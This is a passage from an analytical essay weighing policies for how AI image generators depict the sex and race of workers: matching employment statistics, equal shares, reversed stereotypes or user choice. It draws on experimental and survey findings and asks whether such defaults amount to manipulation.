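The argument is also less urgent because the measured effects are small. Under the middle assumptions from the last section, Stable Diffusion's 18-point gap for women in software would distort a regular user's estimate by about half a point.

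### Matching real statistics

A developer who matches a model's depictions of workers to employment statistics avoids giving a false impression and doesn't need a view about how society ought to be. This seems the natural choice for anyone who takes seriously the Model Spec's line about not shaping humanity.

A single generated picture isn't a statistical claim, since a user who wants an engineer for a slide hasn't asked how many engineers are women. But people in the experiments changed their estimates after seeing generated pictures, so they treat the pictures partly as a sample. The point about single pictures is therefore a better reason not to worry much about small gaps than to ignore large ones.

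It is also hard for any one user to tell whether a model is accurate. If 15% of the engineers it depicts are women, a user who asks for four pictures will get only men 52% of the time. The model would be accurate across a million requests and still look stereotyped to most of its users.

People are less comfortable with matching statistics outside the professions. About a third of American prisoners are Black, compared with about one in seven Americans. A developer who shows mostly male engineers because most engineers are male would have to show prisoners accurately too, and many people who accept the male engineers would object to the prisoners. They may have a good reason, because the same statistical gap does more harm when it links a group with crime than when it links one with engineering. But that reason depends on judging the consequences of an image, which matching statistics was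 supposed to make unnecessary.

Critics of matching also worry that it keeps society from changing. A girl who sees only male engineers, for example, may never consider the job. The experiments give this worry limited support, because in the middle scenario, showing equal shares instead of accurate ones moves people's estimates less than a point further.

### Which country's statistics?

Women are about three-quarters of doctors in Latvia and about a quarter of doctors in Japan. A model that shows women as half of doctors everywhere is off by about 25 percentage points in both countries, and one that uses American figures is wrong almost everywhere. OpenAI acknowledges that its choices may not match the population of any particular region, and says it eventually wants pictures to fit each user's location when the prompt leaves details open.

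Relying on the user's location would help a Latvian making a poster for a Latvian clinic, but a charity worker in Riga may be writing about hospitals in Tokyo. The prompt is often a better guide to where the picture is set, and a model could use the user's location only when the prompt gives no hint of the setting.

Defaults based on local statistics would also show few women in a profession in places where law or custom keeps them out of it. A developer may not want to reproduce that, but it would then be objecting to matching statistics at all.

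Choosing the wrong country probably distorts users' beliefs only a little. In the middle scenario, a 25-point gap shifts a regular user's estimate by about 0.7 points, and people also learn about their own country's doctors from other sources. Users may still mind because the people in the pictures look foreign to them.

### Showing equal shares

Showing groups in equal shares requires no employment data, at least for sex, and treats a person's sex as irrelevant to the job. It also lets people see someone like themselves without making a special request. Metaxa and colleagues found that people felt less welcome in a job when search results under-represented their group, so equal shares might help even if they don't change anyone's estimate of the workforce. I think this is a better argument for equal shares than any effect on norms. In the experiments by Sim and colleagues, pictures with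 equal shares of men and women didn't weaken the association between men and brilliance.

If a model shows each racial group equally often, the result depends on how the developer defines the groups. OpenAI's evaluation uses seven, including East Asian and Southeast Asian, so those two together would make up 29% of the people shown. If the developer merged them, their share would fall to 17%. No fact about society determines which grouping is right. Showing men and women equally often would also underrepresent women in jobs they dominate. Women make up 87% of American nurses but would be 50% of the nurses shown.

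The most serious objection to showing groups in equal numbers is that it hides inequality that still exists. A shift of about one point is unlikely to make many people complacent, but the objection is stronger when the user wants to know what society looks like. If a teacher asks for "a typical American engineering class" for a lesson on inequality, a picture with equal numbers is wrong. Developers can handle this as they do historical scenes, by using equal shares for open prompts and accurate shares when the user asks how things are. As Gemini's failure showed, telling the two kinds of request apart takes careful testing.

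### Reversing the stereotype

The case for showing mostly women as engineers and mostly men as nurses is that such pictures change people's beliefs more than pictures with equal shares of women and men. In the middle scenario, raising the share of women in pictures of engineers from 10% to 85% would shift a regular user's estimate by about 2 points, twice as much as equal shares would. Unlike equal shares, showing mostly women as engineers and mostly men as nurses may also slightly weaken the association between men and brilliance.

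A more careful version of the argument is about compensation. People see engineers in films, advertisements and search results as well, and if women are under-represented there, a model could make up for it. Suppose a fifth of the engineers someone sees come from the model, and the other four-fifths include 10% women. To bring the total to an accurate 15%, the model would have to show

(15 − 0.8 × 10) / 0.2 = 35% women

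That is well short of a reversal. If the aim were equal numbers of women and men overall, even a model that showed only women would raise women's overall share to only 28%. Compensation therefore supports showing more women than there are in reality, but gives little support for reversing the stereotype.

Reversed pictures also have the largest representation gap of the policies discussed here, so they are the hardest to defend as honest and the most likely to annoy someone who just wants a plausible picture of an engineer. An extra point of movement in beliefs doesn't seem to justify these drawbacks.

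### Leaving it to the user

A developer could avoid choosing by asking the user, "Should the engineer be a man or a woman?" This respects what the user wants and avoids the charge of hidden influence. OpenAI already lets users specify such traits in the prompt or adjust the model's behaviour through personalisation settings.

Asking users every time would be tedious, though, and many would have no preference. When software requests pictures automatically, no user is present to answer. The model would still need a default for these cases. Some users would also pick the stereotype, as Gao, Xia and Zhong found when people chose among generated pictures. The people who later see the published picture have no say in that choice.

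A gentler version is to return pictures of several different people and let the user pick one. If every set of four contains two men and two women, the model still defaults to equal shares, but a user who wanted a man doesn't have to ask again, as they might after getting a single picture.

### Is it manipulation?

Manipulation is, roughly, influencing people without their noticing and without giving them reasons to weigh. An image generator fits that description fairly well if its developers make it show a higher share of women among engineers than there really is, so that users who asked only for a picture will think differently about engineering.

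Novelists and television producers also show society as it might be, and few people object. The writers of *New Dawn*, the Rwandan radio drama, set out to change how listeners thought about intermarriage. But listeners know that a drama's writers have a point of view, and can argue with it or turn the drama off. Users may think of an image generator as a neutral tool, and a few companies' tools produce a very large number of pictures. People make more than 3 billion a week with OpenAI's alone, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing* (2026).

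A developer who chose the default in order to influence people can't easily defend it by saying that a one-point influence is too small to count as manipulation, because an effect that small also gives little reason for the policy. The developer would do better to defend the default on other grounds, such as variety or making users feel included. The pictures might be exactly the same, but the company could give its real reason in public without embarrassment.

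Openness also helps. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. By that standard, a developer should publish the shares it aims for, its reasons for choosing them, and the shares its model produces. OpenAI published the shares its model produced in March 2025, so it is disappointing that the two 2026 system cards leave them out.

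Disclosing the policy probably wouldn't undo much of the effect, since pictures changed people's answers even when they knew that a model had made them. Those people didn't know that anyone had chosen the mix to change their minds, and knowing this might have made them more resistant. But few users read system cards, so disclosure lets journalists and researchers hold a company to account while doing little to protect the person looking at the picture. A setting that turns the policy off would protect users better, if they knew about it.

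### What do people say they want?

In their third experiment, Sim and colleagues asked 525 American adults which policy they preferred. The table shortens the wording of the options.

| What AI pictures of professions should show | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| The real numbers of women and men, even if these are unequal | 44% |
| Equal numbers, whatever the real ones are | 32.4% |
| It doesn't matter | 18.3% |
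| More women than men, if this helps reduce inequality | 4% |
| Larger differences than there really are | 1.3% |

Accurate pictures were the most popular choice, at 44%, by a margin too large to be chance, though Sim and colleagues wrongly call this a majority. If the people who said it doesn't matter would accept either policy, about 62% would be content with accurate shares and 51% with equal ones. Hardly anyone wanted exaggerated differences, which audits have found in many generators. A developer that replaced them with either accurate or equal shares would please far more people than it would upset.

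The 4% figure is a less reliable guide to what people think of reversed stereotypes. The option was to show more women than men across professions, but women already outnumber men in nursing. Someone who wanted to see both more male nurses and more female engineers had no option that matched their view.

Each participant had used the simulated image generator before answering. Women who had seen only objects most often preferred accurate shares, while women who had seen equal or reversed pictures most often preferred equal shares. Men mostly preferred accurate shares whatever they had seen. Seeing equal pictures may have made women like the idea more, or women may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The pictures made no significant difference to how acceptable participants rated each policy, so the shift needs replication. If the shift is real, the overall figure of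 32.4% is probably too high for the general public, because two-thirds of the participants had just seen equal or reversed pictures.

These were paid online participants in one country, in February 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that over 1,000 people around the world largely agreed with the Model Spec, but the survey covered how models should behave in general. People can agree that a model shouldn't have an agenda and still disagree about what share of the engineers it depicts should be women, since those who want accurate pictures and those who want equal ones can each think the other side has the agenda.
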